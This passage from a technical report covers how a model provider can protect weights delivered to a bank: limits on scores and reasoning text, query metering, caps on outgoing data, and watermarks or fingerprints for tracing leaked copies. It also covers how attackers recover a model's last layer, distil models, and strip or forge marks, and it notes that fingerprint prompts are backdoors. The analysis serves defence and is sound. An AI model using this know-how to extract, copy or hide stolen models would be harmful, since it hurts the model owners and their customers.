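The provider can build several limits into the software before delivery, so they need little or no work from the bank.

| Limit | Effect on recovery of the last layer | Effect on distillation | What the bank gives up |
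|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold scores and refuse token biases | Blocks the published methods | Small | A measure of confidence and control over word choice |
| Round the scores or return only the highest | Uncertain | Small if the text is available | Some precision |
| Hide the reasoning text | None | More work for the copier | Reasoning that its staff could check |
| Meter queries | Slower | Slows broad copying | Freedom to use the model heavily |

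The easiest choice is to withhold scores and refuse biases. The bank could still have a list of forbidden words, which Carlini and colleagues suggest as a replacement for biases. Finlayson and colleagues would rather keep the scores available, because customers can use them to detect an unannounced change of model. The bank needs this less, since attestation already identifies the version it is running.

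Returning only the highest scores hides a lot about the others. Suppose the model has five tokens, each with a weight of e raised to the power of its score, and the API reveals the top two weights, 6 and 2. Each of the three hidden tokens could weigh anything from 0 to 2, so together they could hold between nothing and 6 ÷ (8 + 6), or 43%, of the probability. Nie and colleagues calculated the upper limit in the same way for their mathematics model and found that it averaged 91% when 20 of the model's 151,936 scores were revealed. If the API returns actual probabilities, the customer also learns the hidden tokens' total share, which averaged 18%, but not how it divides among them. This uncertainty does little to protect the provider, because the model's text can pass on 96% of the skill.

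Light rounding probably wouldn't hide the width, because Carlini and colleagues could still see the drop in singular values when models used 16-bit numbers. They tested adding noise only in preliminary experiments and warned that it could make the model less useful. An easier defense is to add weak, meaningless patterns to the last layer, which they used to make a version of GPT-2 with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

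Most providers of closed models hide the full reasoning and show a summary. Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. After reinforcement learning, student models trained with the help of summaries did about as well as those trained on the full reasoning, for the two models where the researchers could compare them. Summaries can look like a good defence when students are tested after distillation alone. The study used only students with three billion parameters and mathematical problems, so the result may not hold for larger students or other tasks. Withholding the summaries too would give a copier less to work with, but a loan officer might then have no way to check how the model reached its answer.

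Providers could also alter the text to make it worse training material. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that rewritten reasoning harmed stronger students more than weaker ones. Independent tests of other such defences are less encouraging. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues let the student give more weight to the most useful examples, which raised its accuracy by about half over ordinary training. Generating text took 1.6 times as long with their own defence as with none, and 2.9 times as long with the leading alternative. Javaheri and colleagues found that students trained on mildly altered text caught up after reinforcement learning, even when the alteration had reduced the teacher's performance by 10% to 30%.

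The US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Help Net Security reports that they also suggest secretly moving such users to a weaker model. A bank could hardly accept this, because a false alarm might change its answers about a loan without anyone knowing.

### Metering inside the protected boundary

One answer rarely shows whether a customer is copying the model, so Javaheri and colleagues argue for defences that analyse many queries together. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) likewise judges a defence by how many queries the attacker can make and how many different prompts they have. A provider can limit the number of queries without reading any prompts.

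The attested outer layer of the serving program could count tokens and stop when the bank has used up a signed monthly allowance. If the bank needed more, the provider would send another signed message, which an employee could carry into an isolated site on a drive. The counter must survive a restart and resist tampering. If the program kept it on an ordinary disk, an administrator could restore an earlier copy and use the same allowance again. A chip whose counter can only go up would prevent this.

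Suppose the bank's staff hold 10,000 conversations a day and the allowance matches that use. Even if the bank used the whole allowance for copying, collecting 16 million exchanges would take 4.4 years. Collecting the 2,000 solutions in Nie and colleagues' experiment would take less than five hours. Metering can therefore slow an attempt to copy a model's general abilities, but any allowance large enough for the bank's work would also let the bank copy a narrow skill.

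The provider could add a checker that flags signs of copying, such as thousands of unrelated exam questions. Copiers who use a public API can spread their queries over many accounts and companies, but in a private installation one checker can monitor all the queries, which should make copying easier to detect. However, the bank's legitimate overnight work may also look like copying, and Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers have often evaded earlier detectors of this kind.

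### Capping outgoing data

Weights take up far more space than answers, so a limit on outgoing data can block bulk theft while leaving normal use alone. A 500-token answer is about two kilobytes of text, and 10,000 such answers a day make 20 megabytes. At that rate, one terabyte of weights would take

1,000,000 megabytes ÷ 20 megabytes a day = 50,000 days

or about 137 years.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
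|---|---|
| None, on a link that carries ten billion bits a second | 13 minutes |
| The most text the server can write, 20 kilobytes a second | 1.6 years |
| The bank's normal use, 20 megabytes a day | 137 years |

The second row shows why the provider should base the cap on the bank's normal use rather than the server's maximum speed. In 1.6 years the model would lose much of its value, but it might still be worth stealing. A thief who compressed the weights to half their size could steal them in half the time, which matters for the second row and hardly at all for the third.

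The cap works only if the thief can't remove it, so the bank's firewall, which the bank's administrators control, is a poor place for it. The provider could put the cap in the attested outer layer, though someone who exploited a bug there might switch it off. A separate confidential virtual machine that only counts and forwards bytes would be harder to attack. It would need some extra engineering from the provider but no work from the bank.

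A cap on output doesn't stop someone who reads the weights with a memory probe or decrypts the delivered file with a stolen key, because neither method requires sending the weights through the serving program. It also can't protect small secrets, such as the architecture or a company's fine-tuned additions to an open model. Under a cap of 20 megabytes a day, 100 megabytes of additions would get out in five days.

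## Tracing a leaked copy

If the weights get out despite these protections, a copy may turn up on a competitor's service or a file-sharing site. The provider then wants to show that the suspect model is its own and find out which customer's copy was leaked. Chrapek and colleagues describe such methods as detecting theft after the fact rather than actively protecting the model. The methods may still deter a customer with a lot to lose.

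Tracing deters theft only if somebody is likely to find the copy. Suppose a stolen model has a 20% chance of surfacing, and the provider has a 95% chance of recognising it when it does. The thief's risk of being detected is then 0.2 × 0.95 = 19%, and a perfect test would raise it only to 20%. A bank that secretly ran a stolen copy on its own servers would not let outsiders query it, so tracing works best against someone who sells the copy or offers it as a service.

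A provider can place a mark in the weights, train the model to give chosen answers to secret prompts, or compare properties that any copy inherits. Researchers call these methods watermarks or fingerprints but use the terms inconsistently. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, treats model watermarks as a kind of fingerprint.

| Technique | Work before delivery | Access needed to the suspect model | Can it name the customer? |
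|---|---|---|---|
| Mark in the weights | Change each copy slightly | Usually the weights | Yes |
| Secret prompts | Train the model on chosen answers | Questions and answers | Yes, if copies have different prompts |
| Inherited properties | None | The weights or internal activations | No |

### A mark in the weights

*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues at Lenovo, 2025) describes a fairly simple scheme that alters parts of the embedding table so that they satisfy a secret equation. Suppose a calculation on the attention weights gives (2, 1), and a row of the table contains (3, −5). The provider changes −5 to −6 so that 2·3 + 1·(−6) = 0. Dozens of near-zeros under one customer's key are strong evidence that a leaked copy came from that customer, though a single zero could be a coincidence. The calculation uses a product of weights that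 stays the same under several rearrangements a thief might try.

*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) instead puts the mark in a model's choice of experts. Its system, PPMoE, gives each customer a codeword, such as 2-0-3-1. Each position in the codeword has its own secret phrase and four reserved experts, one for each symbol from 0 to 3. When a prompt starts with the phrase for the first position, this customer's copy sends the prompt's last token to the expert reserved for symbol 2. On prompts without a secret phrase, the copy should behave almost like the original.

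The standard codeword has 16 positions, each holding one of four symbols, which allows about 4.3 billion codewords (4¹⁶). The provider trains 64 small sets of changes to the attention weights, one for each symbol at each position, and adds the 16 that spell a customer's codeword to that customer's copy. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training all 64 sets took 1.3 hours on one GPU, and making each copy took 0.6 seconds on a desktop processor. The customer doesn't have to do anything, and its copy runs no slower.

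If the provider has the suspect copy's weights, it can read the codeword by observing which experts run, or by subtracting the original weights to find which sets of changes are present. Both methods correctly read every codeword in 50 copies of each of five models, the largest with about 30 billion parameters. If the provider has only API access, it can compare the suspect's answers with those of differently marked copies. This method took 128 queries per copy and recovered the full codeword in 234 of 240 trials.

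In Liu and colleagues' tests, marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on average, but one model's programming score fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. They call the loss of quality negligible, which seems generous. A provider would have to repeat these tests on its own model before giving the bank a marked copy.

### Secret prompts and the odds of a coincidence

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) start with an ordinary-looking prompt and have the model rank the possible next tokens. They skip the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, pick one of the next three at random, and train the model to give that answer. The answer is sensible but uncommon, so learning it disturbs the model less than learning a random word would. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 24,576 of these prompt-answer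 pairs without a significant drop in its test scores.

Suppose an unrelated model gives one chosen answer with probability 1 in 1,000. The chance that it matches three independent ones is

(1/1,000)³ = 1 in 1,000,000,000

Multiplying the chances is correct only if one match doesn't make the others more likely. If all three answers came from the same obscure web page, a model that had learned the page might give all three. If the first match raised the chance of each of the others to one half, the combined chance would be 1/1,000 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1 in 4,000.

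The provider also has to count the prompts that failed. An unrelated model would match on three or more of 1,000 independent prompts about 8% of the time, so reporting only the matches would overstate the evidence of copying.

Natural-sounding answers are much likelier than 1 in 1,000. Because Nasery and colleagues choose among three tokens, they allow for an unrelated model matching a third of the time, and make up for this by using many prompts. With M prompts, the chance of more than m accidental matches is at most

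exp(−2(m − M/3)² ÷ M)

For more than 60 matches out of 100, this is less than one in a million.

These secret prompts are technically backdoors, hidden inputs that make a model behave in a way its user doesn't expect. An auditor who found one could not easily tell a mark of ownership from a harmful backdoor. The provider should therefore disclose the method to the auditor, and perhaps the prompts too.

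### Comparing what a copy inherits

A provider that never marked its model can compare the suspect's inner workings with its own. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, give both models the same 200 secret prompts and measure how far each layer moves the vector of activations, relative to the vector's original length. If a layer turns (3, 4) into (3, 7), the change has length 3 and the original vector has length 5, so the ratio is 0.6. If a thief reordered the activations throughout the model, the layer would turn (4, 3) into (7, 3), and the ratio would still be 0.6.

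The method correctly sorted all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs in a test on 56 models from seven families. Three earlier methods, which compare the activations themselves, wrongly linked 71% to 100% of the unrelated pairs. Models trained on similar text seem to develop similar activations, so a provider that relied on one of these methods could accuse an innocent competitor.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to compare two models' weights and calculate the exact probability of a false match. Reordering the neurons within a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change a model's behaviour, so the order that training produces is arbitrary. One version of the test shuffles one model's neurons 999 times and checks whether the original order resembles the suspect's more closely than any shuffled order does. For unrelated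 models, this happens once in 1,000 tests.

Faster versions of the test found all 69 related pairs among the 210 pairs of models, including one in which a model had trained on 750 billion more tokens. They also confirmed that the model leaked from Mistral descended from Llama 2. A thief can defeat the exact test by reordering the neurons. The researchers offer a more robust test, but it has no guaranteed error rate.

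If a company fine-tuned an open model, a match may show only that both models were built from the same open model. Even when a model wasn't built from an open one, as with the bank's provider, the comparison can't distinguish one customer's copy from another's.

### Which marks survive changes to the model

A thief may fine-tune the model, quantise it to fewer bits or merge it with another model by combining their weights. *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six secret-prompt methods against such changes. The table gives success rates on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for the older Instructional Fingerprinting, for the method that uses uncommon answers and for the paper's own system, SIMPRINT.

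| Change to the model | Instructional Fingerprinting | Nasery and colleagues | SIMPRINT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on one of three datasets | 70–80% | 81–84% | 100% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 0% | 88% | 100% |
| Merging | 0–100% | 0% | 100% |

Results also varied greatly between models. On Qwen3, Instructional Fingerprinting worked perfectly on the unchanged model but failed after every change. Merging may be a smaller danger for the bank's provider, because it requires a second model with matching grids of weights. A thief would have to make one from the stolen copy or obtain another customer's copy.

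SIMPRINT tolerates damage by spreading a 64-bit signature over 192 ordinary questions with two possible answers each. An error-correcting code turns the signature's 8 bytes into 24, and the provider can recover it if

2 × wrong bytes + unreadable bytes ≤ 16

It can therefore lose up to a third of the bytes to wrong answers, or two thirds to refusals and unclear answers.

Marks in the weights also survived fine-tuning and quantisation well. At least 98% of PPMoE's codeword positions were still readable after fine-tuning, but Liu and colleagues fine-tuned for only 300 short steps, far less than a determined thief might. Quantisation to 4 bits left the codeword readable from the weights. *LineageMark* (2026) put four marks in one model, which would suit a bank that fine-tunes a provider's model and wants to add its own mark. All four were still readable at 8 bits, and each was more than 90%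 readable at 4 bits.

These tests mostly cover ordinary changes, and a thief who knows the method can do more to hide the marks. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks by a dishonest host that serves a stolen model and tries to hide the marks while keeping the answers useful. The attacks evaded eight of ten published schemes completely, and the other two on 94% and 65% of test queries. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that removes secret-prompt marks through further training. SIMPRINT and PPMoE came later, so their good results don't yet include such an attack by independent researchers.

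A dishonest claimant may also forge a mark by choosing the secret code after seeing the model's answers. Suppose a model answers three questions with "tea", "tea" and "coffee", and the claimant wants to read the signature 1-0-1. They can declare that "tea" means 1 in the first question and 0 in the second, and that "coffee" means 1 in the third. Hong and colleagues prevent this by having the owner register a hash of the signature and the secret code with a timestamping service before releasing the model.

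### When two customers compare copies

Giving each customer a different mark creates a new weakness, because two customers can compare their copies and find the differences. Suppose the bank's codeword is 2-0-3-1 and an insurer's is 2-1-3-0. If they average their weights, the symbols in the first and third positions stay at full strength. In the second and fourth positions, the provider finds both 0 and 1 at half strength. The bank and the insurer would produce this result, but so would two customers with codewords 2-0-3-0 and 2-1-3-1. If both pairs exist, the provider can't tell which pair made the leaked copy.

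PPMoE accuses no one in such a case. It assigns codewords at random, using a method designed to trace colluders, and longer codewords make ambiguity rarer. The table shows the largest group tested in which it identified every colluder in every trial.

| Number of customers | 16-position codewords | 32-position codewords |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 colluders | 64 colluders |
| 1,000 | 8 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 8 |

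The provider needs the weights for this test, and the colluders used only a simple attack, averaging their copies. Older schemes did worse. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) found that when several customers colluded, existing schemes for image models typically read less than 70% of a mark's bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

To evade tracing by secret prompts, colluders can run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree. Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving each prompt to a random selection of copies. In their test, each of 2,048 prompts had a 24.3% chance of going into any given copy. Three colluders would therefore share about 0.243³ × 2,048 ≈ 29 prompts, and because their copies agree on these, the colluders would not know to refuse. An innocent customer's copy would contain only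 about seven of those 29, which distinguishes it from the colluders' copies. Larger groups are much harder to trace, and the number of prompts that guarantees success grows about 770-fold between three and five colluders. But running five copies for every question makes the stolen service five times as expensive.

### Marks that survive distillation

A model distilled from the provider's answers contains none of its weights. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) points out that training on ordinary inputs does not push a student model to learn a mark in the teacher's weights or in its replies to special prompts. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to count a distilled model as independent, and PPMoE assumes that the thief lacks the resources for large-scale distillation.

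The mark therefore has to be in the ordinary text the student learns from. *TextSeal* (2026) biases the choice of words in a secret pattern. After a 3-billion-parameter student trained on a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems, the pattern was still clearly detectable in the student's predictions. In a private installation, the attested serving software could add such a pattern to every answer. That would help detect a bank distilling the model through the approved software, but a thief with the weights could run them without that software.

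Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, train the mark into the model itself. In a chosen field, such as mathematics or medicine, their model tends to build its concluding sentences according to secret patterns of meaning. The provider asks 100 new questions in that field and counts the conclusions that fit. The researchers estimated that an unmarked model fits at most 2.95% of the time. To keep false accusations below 1 in 1,000, they set the threshold at

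2.95 + √(50 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5, rounded up to 22

A student exceeded this threshold when only 5% of its training data came from the marked field. The researchers tested models of 3 and 7 billion parameters and looked for the owner's mark, not a particular customer's. To trace a distilled copy to the bank, the provider would need a separate pattern for each customer, distinct enough to tell apart.

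### From a match to a claim against the bank

A customer's mark identifies the copy but not who leaked it. An intruder may have stolen it from the bank, or someone at the provider may have leaked it. The provider also holds all 64 sets of changes, so a dishonest employee there could make a new copy with the bank's codeword and blame the bank. An independent party could reduce this risk by assigning the codewords and making the marked copies, but the provider would then have to trust that party with its weights.

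The provider also needs access to the suspect model. Liu and colleagues expect owners to query a public service first, then obtain the weights through a court order or by buying them on the grey market. Neither route is quick, and if a bank keeps its copy private, the provider has little evidence to show a court. An agreement could instead let a neutral auditor inspect the models on the bank's servers, under rules that prevent the auditor from seeing client files.

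The same agreement could forbid the bank from merging the model with others, passing it on or training other models on its answers. It could also specify which test the auditor will use and how many matches count as evidence of copying, so that the parties don't argue about the statistics after a leak. When the contract ends, the bank could return the drives and any hardware that belongs to the provider. Returning them would not prove that no other copy exists, so the right to an audit should last for some time afterward.
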